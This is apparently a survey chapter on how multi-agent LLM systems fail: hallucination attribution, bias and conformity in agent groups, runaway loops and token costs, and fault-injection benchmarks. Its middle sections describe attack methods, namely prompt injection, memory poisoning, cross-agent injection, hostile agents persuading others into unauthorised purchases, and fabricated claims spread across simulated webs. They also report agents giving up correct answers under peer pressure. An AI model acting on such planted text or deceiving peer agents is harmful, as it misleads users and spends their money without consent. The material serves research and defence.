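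Liu and colleagues use "hallucination" broadly. They kept only runs that ended in a plausible answer, and labelled a run as hallucinated if that answer was wrong. The responsible step is the earliest one whose correction would have made the final answer right:

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : y(\tau) \neq y^{\text{gt}} \ \text{and}\ y(\tau^{(t)}) = y^{\text{gt}}\,\}.$$

Here $y(\tau)$ is the answer from run $\tau$, $y^{\text{gt}}$ is the correct answer, and $\tau^{(t)}$ is the run that would follow if step $t$ were corrected. An arithmetic error qualifies, and Zhang and colleagues would probably call it a wrong action. A false message from the user also qualifies, even if the agent followed it faithfully.

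They developed the categories from 140 runs, using grounded theory as the MAST group did. The numbers in brackets are runs.

| Category | Runs | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 67 | Nonexistent or misleading facts (37); subgoals that don't fit the task (30) |
| Retrieval | 82 | Inaccurate query (18); factually incorrect material retrieved (18); summary that misrepresents the material (46) |
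| Reasoning | 118 | Faulty inference about facts (18), science (37), mathematics (45) or general tasks (18) |
| Human interaction | 73 | Incorrect message from the user (73) |
| Tool use | 103 | Required call missing (32); wrong arguments (36); unnecessary call (23); conflicting parallel calls (12) |

Ten graduate-level annotators judged whether each run was hallucinated. For each hallucinated run, they also recorded a category, the responsible step and an explanation of the cause. Before discussing their differences, they agreed on 98.9% of the verdicts, 81.9% of the categories and 77.9% of the steps. These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement, and the annotators worked from language models' suggestions, which may have made them more likely to choose the same step.

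The table gives the percentage of hallucinated runs in which each of the 13 tested models named the right step after reading the whole run at once.

| Model | Planning | Retrieval | Reasoning | Human interaction | Tool use | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 25.4 | 45.1 | 64.4 | 50.7 | 14.6 | 41.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 20.9 | 42.7 | 54.2 | 43.8 | 15.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 29.9 | 28.1 | 53.4 | 61.6 | 3.9 | 35.0 |
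| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 26.9 | 30.5 | 44.9 | 43.8 | 19.4 | 33.4 |
| GPT-5 | 31.3 | 26.8 | 57.6 | 39.7 | 4.9 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 19.5 | 28.8 | 41.1 | 8.7 | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 14.9 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 21.9 | 7.8 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.5 | 28.1 | 17.0 | 23.3 | 3.9 | 15.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.5 | 1.2 | 15.3 | 12.3 | 6.8 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.5 | 3.7 | 9.3 | 13.7 | 6.8 | 7.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10.5 | 4.9 | 6.8 | 5.5 | 8.7 | 7.2 |
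| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | 6.1 | 5.9 | 13.7 | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 4.1 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Random guess | 9.6 | 8.8 | 10.3 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 8.7 |

(The abstract gives 11.6% for tool use as if it were the best model's score. It is the average of the five proprietary models.)

GPT-5 does worse than a random guess on tool use, probably because it often failed to notice any problem. A model that judges a run to be correct names no step, which counts as a miss. Liu and colleagues had an LLM grade the models' explanations from 1 to 5, and GPT-5 averaged 0.6 on tool use. Since the minimum grade is 1, at least about two in five of those runs must have received no grade. When a tool call is missing, nothing in the trace looks wrong. Ambiguous labels are probably not the main problem, because annotators agreed on the responsible step more often in tool-use tasks (85.4%) than in any other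 domain.

Detection was weak overall. GPT-5 gave the right verdict on 70.6% of runs, while a detector that called every run hallucinated would have been right on 63.9%. The step was easier to locate when the model read the run one step at a time and stopped at the first error it detected. GPT-5 found 42.7% of the steps this way, but used more than three times as many tokens. With the standard prompt, its accuracy at locating the step fell from 40.3% on runs of up to five steps to 23.9% on runs of eleven or more.

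These scores are probably lower than the models would achieve on an ordinary sample. Liu and colleagues first had GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B judge every run, and discarded those on which all four agreed. These four were also among the models tested. The benchmark also provides little evidence about how errors spread between agents. Only 187 runs come from Magentic-One and OWL, the two frameworks in which a coordinator directs specialised agents, and the labels don't record which agents repeated an error.

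### Stereotypes in a group

Bias is harder to define than hallucination, which can be checked against facts. The literature uses the word for two problems, and a team can have either without the other. One is stereotyped output, such as assuming that the nurse in a story is a woman. The other is a distortion of the group's judgement, as when an agent gives up a correct answer because the majority disagrees.

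Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Cost of Intelligence*, tested for stereotypes with multiple-choice questions that don't contain enough information to answer. In one set, BBQ, the right choice is "unknown" and the other two options each express a stereotype. Four agents answered separately, then read one another's answers and reasons and revised their own, for up to four turns. The researchers told them to cooperate, debate or compete, depending on the condition. In some teams the agents had no social identities, and in others they spoke as members of the conflicting groups in the question. The table gives robustness on BBQ, meaning the share of conversations that ended without a stereotyped answer. The first number in each cell is for agents without identities, and the second is for agents with conflicting ones.

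| | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.931 / 0.864 | 0.660 / 0.499 | 0.478 / 0.359 |
| Four, cooperating | 0.931 / 0.843 | 0.596 / 0.406 | 0.394 / 0.308 |
| Four, debating | 0.928 / 0.776 | 0.641 / 0.438 | 0.433 / 0.333 |
| Four, competing | 0.865 / 0.267 | 0.532 / 0.177 | 0.386 / 0.180 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that communication can amplify bias, but comparing the first row with the others overstates the effect. A team counts as robust only if *all four* agents avoid the stereotype, so it has four chances to fail. If four Llama agents each had a 66% chance of a neutral answer and never spoke to each other, all four would be neutral in only 19% of cases if their errors were independent ($0.66^4$), and in 66% if they always erred on the same questions. The observed 59.6% lies between these two figures, so it doesn't show how the discussion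 affected bias.

Comparisons between teams of equal size are more reliable, and they show that competition causes most of the harm, above all between agents with conflicting identities. Reducing the links between agents also helped. With five cooperating GPT-4o-mini agents, robustness rose from 0.818 when every agent could read every other to 0.869 when they were linked in a chain. Nguyen and colleagues also counted how many agents gave stereotyped answers before and after talking, which avoids the problem of the four chances. With conflicting identities, the count more than doubled for a small GPT model under cooperation and debate, and more than tripled for Qwen under competition. Most of the spread happened in the first round.

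Reasoning from several points of view can also reduce stereotyping. *Multi-Persona Thinking for Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that using several personas lowered a bias score on BBQ from 0.0301 to 0.0053, a drop of 82%. The starting score was already low, and using several personas differs from having several agents pass messages. But the result fits the table above, where identities did little harm to cooperating agents and a great deal to competing ones.

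### Following the majority

Experiments on conformity usually borrow psychologist Solomon Asch's design from the 1950s, in which a person answers after several others have agreed on a wrong answer. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) put 3,299 reasoning questions to 11 models, first alone and then after six peers who all gave the same answer. When the peers were wrong, the largest models from five series abandoned an average of 23.5% of the correct answers they had given alone. GPT-4o abandoned 24.4%, and Llama-3.1-405B abandoned 10.0%.

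The same tendency helps when the peers are right. Qwen2-7B adopted the peers' correct answer on 98.7% of the questions it had got wrong alone, but it also followed wrong peers away from 95.3% of its correct answers, so it was essentially copying. Llama-3.1-70B rarely followed its peers at all, giving up 9.2% of its correct answers when they were wrong and accepting only 12.0% of their corrections when they were right. Llama-3.1-405B was better at telling right peers from wrong ones, accepting 29.0% of corrections and giving up 10.0% of its correct answers. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) makes the same distinction in group discussions and finds that a single switch to a better majority can turn the group's gain from working together from negative to positive, while a switch to a worse one can do the reverse.

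The peers' track record also affected the results. When the peers had been wrong in earlier rounds but then gave the right answer, the five models abandoned 47.2% of the answers they had got right alone, even though the peers now agreed with those answers. Weng and colleagues interpret this as learned distrust, but a conversation full of wrong answers may also make a model perform worse.

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested whether a model's conformity depends on who its peers are. They gave 12 open-weight models nine tasks, each time with seven peers who agreed on a wrong answer. Without group labels, the models switched to that answer in 13.3% of trials, or about 10.8% without Llama-3.2-3B, a small model that switched in 40.8%. Other trials grouped the models and peers as AI or human, by model family, or by an arbitrary colour, blue or green. The models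 switched in 16.7% of trials when the peers belonged to their own group and in 7.6% when they belonged to another. Peers of the other colour lowered the rate most, to 4.2%, so the models were not resisting because they had checked the answer.

In Asch's experiments, one dissenter who gave the right answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. With the models, a correct dissenter from the majority's group made almost no difference. When the majority came from the model's own group and the correct dissenter from the other, conformity rose to 21.4%. Adding an agent from another vendor as an independent critic could therefore increase conformity. Asking the models to reason before answering halved baseline conformity to 6.7% and removed most of the effects of group identity. Soffer and colleagues find lower rates than Weng and colleagues did, but the models, questions and definitions of conformity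 all differ, so this does not prove that newer models conform less.

In these experiments the peers' answers are fixed. In a real discussion every agent may move, and a slight lean can grow. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, models this with an equation from the physics of magnets:

$$m(t+1) = \tanh\left[\frac{J\,m(t) + h}{T}\right].$$

The average opinion $m$ runs from −1 (everyone chooses one option) to +1 (everyone chooses the other), $J$ is the pull towards the others, $h$ is each agent's own slight preference, and $T$ is the amount of randomness. With $J = 1$, $h = 0.05$ and $T = 0.5$, a group that starts evenly divided splits 55 to 45 after one update, 93 to 7 after four, and ends at about 98 to 2. With $T = 2$, the same group never gets past 53 to 47. The behaviour changes at $T = J$, gradually in small groups.

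Okawa used the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, as the counterpart of $T$. Ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents discussed a stock portfolio for seven rounds, and in a second task six GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 agents judged which of two answers was better. At low temperatures, a modest initial preference for American shares in the first task and for GPT-3.5's own answers in the second became a consensus within one or two rounds. Groups were more robust to this effect at temperatures of 0.8 and above, and mixing different kinds of agents also weakened it. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) found a similar pattern in debates between LLM judges, whose biases grew significantly in the first round and showed little sign of shrinking later. In the simulated network of *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026), some agents were biased from the start, and both the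 opinions and the wording of the other agents drifted.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, give an example of a view that seems to have been lost in discussion. They had Claude Opus 4.6 forecast 100 prediction-market questions in five arrangements. One question was whether the price of US crude oil would reach $100 in April, which it did. Three agents that answered independently gave an average probability of 0.58, a planner with specialists gave 0.55, and a pipeline gave 0.85. Three agents that criticised one another's forecasts ended at 0.12, and a group that talked until it agreed ended at 0.15.

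Nechepurenko and Shuvalov attribute this to pressure on the minority, which is plausible and matches the debates in which correct dissenters gave way to the group. But they infer the suppression from the final forecasts and don't report what the critics believed before they talked, so all three might have started low. This question is also one of the three on which the arrangements differed most. Its squared error alone accounts for about 0.006 of the 0.011 by which peer critique trailed independent forecasts over the whole set. None of the differences between arrangements was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

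### Why one trace rarely shows a bias

A single trace may not reveal bias. Suppose the travel team offers a user called Kwame a hostel, and the trace lists price as the reason. Nothing in the trace is false or unreasonable. The bias would become visible only if the team offered a hotel to a user called Oliver who had sent the same request, and if this kept happening with other pairs of names. Detecting conformity also requires a comparison, with the answer the agent would have given alone. A debate that begins with separate answers records that answer, but a pipeline does not. BBQ avoids the need for a comparison by leaving out the evidence, so any answer other than "unknown" is unsupported. Real requests usually contain some evidence, which can make a biased choice look justified.

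Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, built the comparison into their measure. Their agents predicted which students would fail a course. In the biased runs, some agents had a covert instruction to favour one gender in borderline cases, and the clean runs were otherwise identical. With $b$ for the predicted failure rate in the clean run, $r$ for the rate in the biased run, $f$ for the favoured group and $\bar f$ for the other, the shift is

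$$\text{FBS} = (b_f - r_f) + (r_{\bar f} - b_{\bar f}).$$

If the rate for women falls from 30% to 20% and the rate for men rises from 30% to 35%, the shift is 0.15. The clean run is needed to tell how much of the 15-point gap came from the instruction rather than from the students' records.

Wu and colleagues tried the instruction on a single predictor and on a larger system that added an agent that explained patterns in the data, a conventional statistical predictor, and a judge that decided only when the two predictions disagreed. The table shows the shifts towards women on a set of 395 mathematics students.

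| Model | Lone agent, biased | System, one agent biased at a time (sum of three shifts) | System, all three agents biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.088 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.171 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| Gemini-3 | 0.387 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.290 | 0.128 | 0.083 |
| Qwen3.6+ | 0.296 | 0.194 | 0.143 |

They conclude that interaction amplifies bias beyond the sum of the separate shifts, and emphasise Gemini-3, whose joint shift of 0.366 is nearly twice that sum. Their results support this for Gemini-3 and GPT-5.4 but not for the other three models. For every model except GPT-5.4, the system with all its agents biased shifted less than a lone biased agent. This is probably largely due to the statistical predictor, which never saw the biasing instruction. When only the predicting agent was biased, adding the statistical predictor and the judge cut the average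 shift by 74%.

The researchers planted these biases, so the experiment can't show how often agents develop them unprompted. Comparisons like this one also need a lot of data. Even with 395 students in both conditions, Wu and colleagues report DeepSeek's joint shift as 0.083 ± 0.050, a margin more than half the size of the shift.

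## How do exhaustion and textual manipulation disrupt a group of agents?

Exhaustion, the runaway use of time, tokens or tool calls, shows up in usage measurements, whereas a biased itinerary can look reasonable at every step. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), a proposal for capping agents' resource use, tracks tokens, tool calls, running time and the size of the data that tools return. But a high number doesn't prove that something went wrong. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) reports 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question for a debate among three agents, and 900 to 4,800 for three independent answers followed by a vote. Using 30,000 tokens would be ordinary for the debate but alarming for the vote, so identifying runaway use requires a comparison with a budget or with clean runs of the same system.

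### Loops with no effective limit

Agents work in loops by design, and most frameworks offer a setting that ends a loop after a fixed number of turns. Developers sometimes leave it out or put it in the wrong place. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, wrote a program that searches source code for loops that can keep calling models or tools without an effective limit. They ran it on 6,549 open-source agent projects and confirmed by hand 68 such loops in 47 of them.

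| What repeats | Loops | How it continues |
|---|---|---|
| Retries | 17 | The program rejects an output and asks for another |
| Tool calls | 16 | The loop runs for as long as the model requests tools |
| Conversation between agents | 14 | Nothing limits the number of turns |
| Workflow steps | 9 | A later step leads back to an earlier one |
| Messages | 7 | A message re-enters the system as new input |
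| Delegation or evaluation | 5 | Feedback sends the work round again |

Retry loops can turn a small formatting error into many extra model calls. LiteRAG asks a model for a plan and asks again whenever it can't parse the answer, with no limit on the number of attempts. When an assistant published by NVIDIA receives an empty or malformed answer, it adds a request for "a real output" to the history and calls the model again, so each prompt is longer than the last.

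A limit helps only if it covers the whole loop. Suppose the Lisbon team's planner and researcher may exchange at most ten messages, but a reviewer can send the plan back any number of times. The conversation can then restart forever. Agents can also get stuck when no agent rejects anything. For example, the planner asks the researcher to confirm the dates, and the researcher asks the planner to confirm them first, even though every message is a sensible reply to the one before.

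Hou and colleagues read code rather than traces, so their results show what could happen but give little evidence of how often it does. The 47 projects are 0.7% of those searched, but that share is not a failure rate. The search also leaves out agents that stay within a limit but make no progress, so it misses much of what MAST calls step repetition.

### Why forty turns cost four times as much as twenty

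Suppose each turn adds 500 tokens to the conversation, and whichever agent is speaking rereads the whole history. Turn $k$ then involves $500k$ tokens, counting the new message, and $n$ turns cost

$$T(n) = 500\,(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = 250\,n(n+1).$$

Twenty turns use 105,000 tokens and forty turns use 410,000. The fortieth turn alone uses 20,000, even though it adds no more to the conversation than the first.

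Broadcasts make this worse, because every message enters every agent's history. If $a$ agents each send 500 tokens to all the others in every round, $r$ rounds cost

$$500\,a\left[\frac{a\,r(r-1)}{2} + r\right].$$

Over twenty rounds that comes to 885,000 tokens for three agents and 3.48 million for six, so doubling the team almost quadruples the cost.

Large tool results have a similar effect. *Bounded Autonomy* points out that a tool's output uses tokens only when it becomes part of a model's input. But if a 10,000-token web page enters the history at turn 5 of 20 and stays there, the agents read it sixteen times. This uses 160,000 tokens, more than the rest of the conversation.

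*Your Token Is Gone* (2026) measures token use in loops that researchers provoked deliberately, as a way to tie up agents that run scams. A single agent that kept rewriting and criticising its own work had used 6,976 tokens after five rounds and 1,333,546 after fifty. From round 15 onwards, every call filled the model's context window of 32,768 tokens, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. Token use per round then stopped rising, so the quadratic formula no longer applied, but those last 36 rounds still used about 1.18 million tokens.

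A team with a supervisor, two workers and an auditor used 866,520 tokens in fifty rounds, or about 17,330 per round. Three agents without a supervisor used 5,023 to 7,251 per round, because they carried forward a short objection instead of the full transcript. The tasks differed, so the figures can't be used to rank the team designs, but they suggest that developers can use far fewer tokens by limiting what agents carry from one round to the next.

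Exhaustion can also damage the work itself. Of the 68 loops that Hou and colleagues confirmed, 19 could fill the context window, and five could use up the requests that an outside service allows. If the researcher uses all of the hotel site's allowed requests on one page, the planner can't check anything there either. If the software makes room in a full context window by deleting old messages, it might delete the one that states the user's budget.

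### Three points of entry for hostile text

Textual manipulation is false or hostile content that reaches agents through text they read. Solomon and colleagues distinguish three points of entry:

- In *direct prompt injection*, the content is in the user's prompt. Someone sends the Lisbon team a travel request that also contains instructions its developer would never have allowed.
- In *indirect prompt injection*, a tool fetches the content, for example from a hotel's page. The attacker needs no access to the conversation, as *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes, and only has to place text where an agent will look.
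- In *memory poisoning*, the content is in something the agents store and consult later, such as a database of past trips. It can stay there until a different user makes a harmless request.

In a team, the agent that reads the text may not be the one that can act on it. For example, a research agent might open web pages but be unable to spend money, while a booking agent has the user's card but never sees the web. A compromised agent can influence the others by putting instructions into messages they read, which *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) calls cross-agent injection.

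Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, tested that step in five simulated systems, one of which planned trips. They listed 238 harmful actions, such as buying something without permission. In each run, they told one agent to persuade the others to take a particular action while keeping up its normal role. They excluded cases in which the hostile agent could have taken the action alone. The attacks succeeded 40% to 90% of the time, depending on the model, and more capable models were more likely to comply.

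Direct and indirect prompt injection also worked in these systems, but much less well than a hostile agent did. One explanation is that agents trust messages from each other more than text from a user or a web page. Another is that a hostile agent can adapt its arguments over as many as 50 turns, while planted text stays the same.

Text can disrupt a group of agents even if it contains no instructions. Becker and colleagues gave short passages supporting a wrong answer to a group with no deceptive agents. With Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, a relevant false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 0.12 to 0.43, depending on the model and the task. Irrelevant or empty passages of similar length usually lowered accuracy by at most 0.06, so the harm came from the false content rather than the added length.

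Becker and colleagues then gave the passage to one of three agents. With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than letting three agents with the same information vote without talking, and on moral questions it was worse by 0.07 to 0.12. The misinformed agent dissented more often than the others but was no more persuasive than any other dissenter. Others adopted its answer more often when it spoke last. Debate did help in many cases when two or all three agents had read the false passage. The debates used only passages that two LLM judges had confirmed as misleading, so ordinary errors on a web page would probably do less damage.

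### How far does a false claim spread?

*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the spread of 540 invented claims, such as one about a pop group's nonexistent new member. One agent promoted the claim in messages and in articles on a simulated web. Five honest agents searched that web, read messages, kept private notes and said whether they accepted the claim. After ten rounds, average acceptance among the honest agents was 94.5% for Qwen3-32B, 88.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 50.4% for GPT-5.5 and 39.9% for Claude Opus 5. When asked directly, with no articles or messages, none of the ten models tested accepted more than 9.1% of the claims.

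The simulated web contained nothing about the invented people and products except what the agents had written, so believing a plausible article that no evidence contradicted was not obviously a mistake. But the four Qwen models also accepted 82.4% of the claims that contradicted mathematics, physics or an explicit rule, which is harder to justify.

The experiment is also weaker evidence about persuasion between agents than its setting suggests. Yu and colleagues removed the channels one at a time for Qwen3-8B. Acceptance was 84.4% with search, conversation and memory together, 85.0% with search alone and 27.5% with conversation alone, so discussion added nothing to the effect of the search results for this model. The quality of the forgery probably matters too. Claude Opus 5 agents accepted the claim in 47.2% of cases when the fabricator also ran on Opus 5 and all agents could message each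 other, and in 10.0% when it ran on the much smaller Qwen3-8B, although the second test used only 100 claims.

A false statement can also spread without a web. Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, gave five agents partial views of a story in which people move an object around, and asked where it ended up. Together, the agents knew enough to work out the answer. When all of them were honest, most of the group got it right in 72.5% of runs, averaged over GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5. When one key witness lied, this fell to 14.2%. (Neither figure counts the key witness's own vote.)

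In a further test with GPT-5.5, the key witness left before the discussion. The other agents found the truth in 77.5% of runs when the witness left without saying anything useful, and in 30.8% when it left one false statement behind. The lie therefore did much more harm than the loss of the witness, but some of the lies were very hard to refute. In a third of the stories, the witness falsely added one more move after the real last one. An honest agent who saw the real last move could not disprove this, because it might have missed a later one.

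Adding three observers who had seen nothing themselves to the discussion cut the number of false majorities by 90%, but it also made true majorities rarer. Doubt is useful when the team is about to spend somebody's money, but it doesn't help the team find the object.

How agents are connected matters when errors can spread only through messages. In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), researchers made one agent give a wrong answer to questions that the group had got right. The error spoiled the group's answer most often when every agent could message every other, and connecting the agents in a chain reduced this effect by up to 19%. But for most of the models that Yu and colleagues tested, the topology made little difference to final acceptance. All the agents could search the same web, so a false article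 could reach them without passing through messages.

### After the source has gone

In another experiment, Yu and colleagues removed the fabricator at round 5 but left its articles in place. Five rounds later, the rate at which Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B agents accepted its claims had changed by less than one percentage point at every level of plausibility. The agents could still find the articles, so this doesn't show that they kept accepting the claims because of their memories.

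Corrections worked better than general warnings. With Qwen3-8B, a reminder to think independently lowered acceptance of the false claim from 84.4% to 79.7%, articles refuting the claim lowered it to 57.1%, and a correction sent to every agent lowered it to 27.8%. But a general warning can be given before anyone knows that the claim is false. In experiments by Becker and colleagues, one sentence saying that the extra information might be unreliable recovered up to 0.18 of accuracy when agents voted.

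*MemPoison* (2026) tests stored text more directly. Ten agents completed 91% to 97% of their tasks correctly with untampered memory. When memory contained planted text, 55% to 67% of responses moved towards the answer the attacker wanted. The effect was strongest when the software stored text in intact chunks, and weaker when it summarised the text or broke it into separate facts. An ordinary test would miss this weakness, because it appears only when a request retrieves the planted text. *AgentCanary* (2026) reports similar behaviour across sessions and attributes it to agents that trust retrieved memories without rechecking them.

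### One sign, several origins

Textual manipulation is one possible cause of exhaustion in a system. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026), a guide to a personal agent, lists misconfiguration, attacks and abnormal model behaviour as causes of a surge in token use. It also cites an attack through a malicious add-on that raised token use up to ninefold. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) describes manipulated tools that lead an agent through long chains of calls but still let it finish the task correctly, so a detector that checks only answers would miss the manipulation.

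Manipulation can also look like hallucination. If an attacker adds "breakfast included" to the hotel's page, the planner and writer produce the same itinerary as they did when the researcher invented the breakfast. A reader can tell the two cases apart only if the trace contains the page, because the researcher's message matches the page only in the attack. Solomon and colleagues found that their classifier tended to mistake attacks for hallucinations.

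It therefore helps to label each failure by its *origin* and its *visible sign*. The origin is the model, the design, the environment or an adversary. The sign appears in the meaning of the text, in time and cost, or in both.

| Case | Origin | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher reports a breakfast that the hotel's page never mentions | Model | Meaning |
| A program keeps requesting a plan because it can't parse the answers | Design | Time and cost |
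| The hotel's own page still shows last year's price, and the team plans with it | Environment | Meaning |
| Paid promoters fill the web with articles about a smart wristband that doesn't exist, and AI assistants recommend it | Adversary | Meaning |
| A manipulated tool leads the team through dozens of needless calls before it delivers a correct itinerary | Adversary | Time and cost |

(The wristband is a real case from 2026, which Yu and colleagues describe.)

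The origin of a failure can be debatable. In the second case, the model also contributed by producing unreadable plans, but a limit on retries would have contained the damage. The "Hugging Face platform crisis" likewise had two causes, a logging bug and a model's fabrication. Under the earliest-fault rule of Wang and colleagues, the origin of the crisis would be the design, while the origin of the retry loop would be the model's first unreadable plan, even though the developer can fix the loop without changing the model.

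A detector can read the visible sign of a failure directly from the trace, but it often has to infer the failure's origin. *Clawdrain* (2026), a study of attacks on token budgets, observes that evaluations rarely separate resource use from task completion and correctness. If a dataset allows only one label per run, a run that produces a correct itinerary but uses fifty times the usual number of tokens must be labeled either a success or an attack, even though it is both.

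## How is a fault-injection benchmark built?

In fault injection, researchers cause the fault themselves, so they know its type, place and time before anyone reads the trace. Without injection, annotators have to work out what went wrong in a failed run, and they can be mistaken. Engineers have long tested distributed software by injecting faults, a practice called chaos engineering.

In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used fault injection to build AgentChaosBench, which tests whether a detector can diagnose a fault from the trace alone. They ran five multi-agent systems on five inputs each, once with each of ten kinds of fault and once with no fault as a control, which gives $5 \times 11 \times 5 = 275$ traces. Building such a benchmark takes nine steps: choose the systems and tasks, define the faults, choose where each fault enters, record clean runs, inject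 the faults, check that they took effect, remove markers that would give them away, withhold the labels from the detector, and score its diagnoses.

### Systems and tasks

The five systems come from AI-NativeBench, an open-source suite of agent applications with a public dataset, *AI-NativeBench Data*. The SQL Assistant turns a question into a database query, checks the query against rules, runs it and explains the result. The others write books, social media posts and landing pages, or assess job candidates. Each system has three to five agents and four to nine tools.

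Zhang and colleagues wanted systems that call real tools, delegate work between agents, run long enough for a fault to spread, and have a fixed test of success. In all five systems, agents delegate through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), so the same injection code works at the same points in each system.

Every agent runs on Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. The researchers host it themselves, so no vendor can change it between runs. They also set the sampling temperature to 0, which keeps repeated runs similar because the model always picks the most likely next token. However, all 275 traces come from this one small model, and a stronger one might react differently to the same fault, for example by noticing that a tool's answer makes no sense.

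### Ten faults and the signs they leave

*ReliabilityBench* (2026), which measures how well agents withstand faults, defines a fault by its probability, its effect on the tool's response and whether a retry can succeed. A benchmark for diagnosis also needs to specify where the fault enters and what sign it should leave in the trace. The table gives both for AgentChaosBench. A *delegation* is a request from one agent for another to do part of the work, and a *guardrail* is a check that blocks requests that break a rule.

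| Fault | Enters at | What the injector does | Sign in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool failure | Tool call | Returns an error instead of a result | Error status on the tool's span |
| A2A timeout | Delegation | Makes the delegation exceed its time limit | Timeout error on the delegation's span |
| Tool latency | Tool call | Holds back the response for about 15 seconds | The tool's span is 15 seconds longer |
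| A2A latency | Delegation | Holds back the response for about 15 seconds | A longer delegation, blurred by the other agent's variable working time |
| Infinite loop | Tool call | Forces the agent to repeat a call until it reaches a limit | At least three calls with the same tool and input |
| Tool misroute | Tool call | Sends the call to a different tool | A different tool from the clean run, with unsuitable data |
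| Agent misroute | Delegation | Sends the task to the wrong agent | A different recipient from the clean run |
| Context overflow | Model call | Adds an oversized response to the model's context | An output more than 1.3 times the size of the clean one |
| Output corruption | Tool call | Changes the content of a tool's response | An output that differs from the clean run |
| Guardrail bypass | Guardrail | Lets through a request that the guardrail should block | A "pass" for a request that breaks a rule |

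All ten faults come from the agents' surroundings. None covers a researcher agent that misreads a hotel's price table, though a hotel page that shows January's price for June would count as output corruption. Some of the names suggest more severe faults than the signs require. The loop is finite, and an output of 1.3 times the normal size, the minimum for context overflow, may not overflow anything. The injected responses may have been much larger, but a detector that takes "context overflow" literally might look for a full context window and find none.

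### Interceptors

Zhang and colleagues inject faults by placing an interceptor, a piece of code, between an agent and whatever it calls. The interceptor passes requests and responses through unchanged until a condition set in its configuration is met. The configuration specifies which boundary to intercept, the condition (which input and which call) and the operation, such as delaying a response, raising an exception or overriding a guardrail's verdict. The agent's code stays the same, and the tool appears slow or broken to the agent.

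Developers can also inject faults at a lower level, by altering the HTTP traffic between agents and the services they call. AgentChaos, a separate project despite its name, does this with 65 fault configurations that need no change to the agent's code. Its developers report on the *agentchaos sdk* package page that existing diagnosis methods identified the fault type correctly less than 53% of the time.

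Two of the faults in AgentChaosBench needed extra care. For the loop fault, the repeated calls use a reserved set of arguments, because repeating the agent's real calls could have disrupted everything it wrote afterwards. For the misrouting fault, the call must reach a tool that behaves differently from the intended one. If it reached a second search engine that returned the same page, the fault would be harmless and its label would be false.

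### Did the fault take effect?

An injection can fail without anyone noticing. If the interceptor is set to inject a fault at the third call to a tool and the agent makes only two, the trace is normal but is still labeled as faulty. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran every input once without a fault and wrote a program that compares each faulty trace with the clean trace of the same input. The program looks for the sign that the table lists for that fault, such as three identical calls for a loop. When the sign was missing, they repaired the injection instead of dropping the case. Dropping such cases would have biased the benchmark toward faults that are easy to see.

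Zhang and colleagues report that eight fault types passed this audit with an unambiguous sign in every case. Tool latency also had a clear effect, with a median difference of 15.0 seconds. For A2A latency, the difference ranged from −3 to +26 seconds across the systems. If the full 15-second delay took effect, a delegation that finished 3 seconds earlier than in the clean run would have finished 18 seconds earlier without the delay. Two runs of the same input, with the same model at temperature 0, can therefore differ by more than the injected delay. Zhang and colleagues kept these cases and acknowledge that the sign is often masked.

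This weakens the claim that any difference between paired traces comes from the fault. An error message or a wrong recipient surely does, but a difference in duration or text length may also come from ordinary variation between runs. A second clean run of each input would show how much the systems vary without a fault, but the dataset has only one.

### Hiding the answer

Each time the injector introduces a fault, it separately records the fault's type, the affected span and the location. The researchers build the labels from this record, then delete every field in the trace that would reveal the answer. Folder names can also reveal it, because the researchers had sorted the files by fault type.

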